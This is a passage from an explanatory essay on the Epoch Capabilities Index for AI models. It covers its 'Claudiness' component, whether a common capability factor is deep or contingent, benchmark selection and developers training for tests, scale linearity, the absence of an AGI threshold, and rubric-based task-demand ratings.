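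Models that scored high on the second component were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

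Half the variation is a lot for one factor to explain, but the figure may overstate how closely abilities are linked. The benchmark scores cover models from several years, and a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged six to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among children of the same age, the correlation would nearly disappear. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which could make models look more uniform than they are.

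Epoch AI calls the two explanations for the common factor "deep" and "contingent". The deep explanation is that one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. The contingent explanation is that the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want them all and developers work on them all.

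The index would look much the same under either explanation, but its value as a sign of AGI would be very different. A higher score should mean that a model is also better at untested tasks if the deep explanation is right, but would mostly reflect how much developers have worked on the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks if the contingent one is. Early language models supported the deep explanation, because training on ordinary web text let them overtake specialised systems on one language task after another. Claudiness slightly favours the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The steady line on WeirdML fits the contingent explanation too. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something truly unusual, but this is hard because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

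### Which tests, and who trains for them

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks, and a different set might produce a different ranking. The evidence so far is reassuring. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with an index built from other benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. The leading models also improved at similar rates, by 1.16 standard deviations a year on the ECI and 1.24 on the other index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, replaced the ECI with two other scales, and neither changed the direction of the two results it checked.

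This shows that the choice among existing benchmarks matters little, at least for models that differ a lot, but not that those benchmarks cover the right things. Most test tasks that software can score, and Ho and colleagues say their own set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The weights are also partly accidental, because splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect count it twice.

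Developers can also train models for the tests. Epoch AI accepts that this can inflate a model's score, and sees some evidence that it happens more with open-weight models, which anyone can download. If so, the index understates the gap between them and the best closed models. Developers may also publish only their most flattering results. Epoch AI therefore runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which limits selective reporting but doesn't correct scores inflated by training for the tests. Neither of the two models that led the index in November met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, so leading the index doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job.

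A single score also doesn't show how a model's abilities vary. A model that excels in one field can get a low score, and two models at 150 might have quite different strengths. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, adjusted to match the main index, so a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with 160 overall. The separate indexes help people choose a model for a particular job, but none of the indexes measure an ability that the benchmarks don't test, such as remembering last month's work.

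### Equal steps and a missing finish line

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that this equality comes from assuming a logistic curve. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as going from 50% to 73%. Another curve might fit the scores equally well but space the models differently.

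The essay treats this as a fairly minor problem. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so changing the curve would change the broad picture little. The essay's larger concern is that benchmarks develop along with the models, because test makers design new ones to separate the best models of the day. If each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, slowing progress could look steady. The method can correct for this by estimating a different slope for each benchmark, but only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. The essay suggests that this kind of measurement error could explain the acceleration of 2024, even though METR's time horizon shows it too.

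That is possible, but the objection is much weaker when ranking models that are far apart. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 on any reasonable curve. It is also reasonable to compare rates of progress over a few years, as Epoch AI does with its 6 and 14 points, as long as nobody treats the ratio as exact.

The index can't show how far away AGI is, because it has no maximum and no score marks the point at which a model matches people. Extending the trend gives a score of about 169 for December 2026, which means only that a model with that score should do a certain amount better on benchmarks than one at 150.

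Adding people to the scale would not easily solve this. GPT-4o failed nearly all the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but could answer far more science questions than most people can. An ordinary adult would rank well above GPT-4o on the puzzles and below it on a science exam, so no single position on the scale could predict both results.

### Rating the tasks

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use several scales instead of one. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), language models follow written rubrics to rate what each task demands. The researchers use these ratings to profile a benchmark's demands and a model's abilities, then use the profiles to predict which tasks the model will complete.

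Suppose a question about a rare disease rates 4 for specialist knowledge and 1 for reasoning, while a logic puzzle rates 0 for knowledge and 4 for reasoning. A model that can usually handle demands of up to 4 for knowledge and 2 for reasoning should answer the question and fail the puzzle. The ECI would just give a model with such uneven results a middling score. A profile of a benchmark's demands could also reveal poor construct validity, such as a reasoning test whose questions mostly demand knowledge.

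The ADeLe Team, which promotes this method, argues that an average score is useful only when the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the system. That resemblance was a fair assumption when each system had one job, but people use language models for an ever wider range of tasks. With demand ratings, someone could rate a new task and estimate a model's chance of success on it without waiting for a benchmark of similar tasks.

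But the ratings depend on the rubrics and on how well language models apply them. Researchers also have to choose the scales, as they do when they list human mental abilities. And a task may be hard for a machine for reasons that no rubric covers. Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, partly test a model's vision, so a rating for reasoning alone would predict models' scores badly. With enough of the right scales, people could define AGI as a minimum level on each and measure how far a model falls short, but they would first have to agree on those levels.
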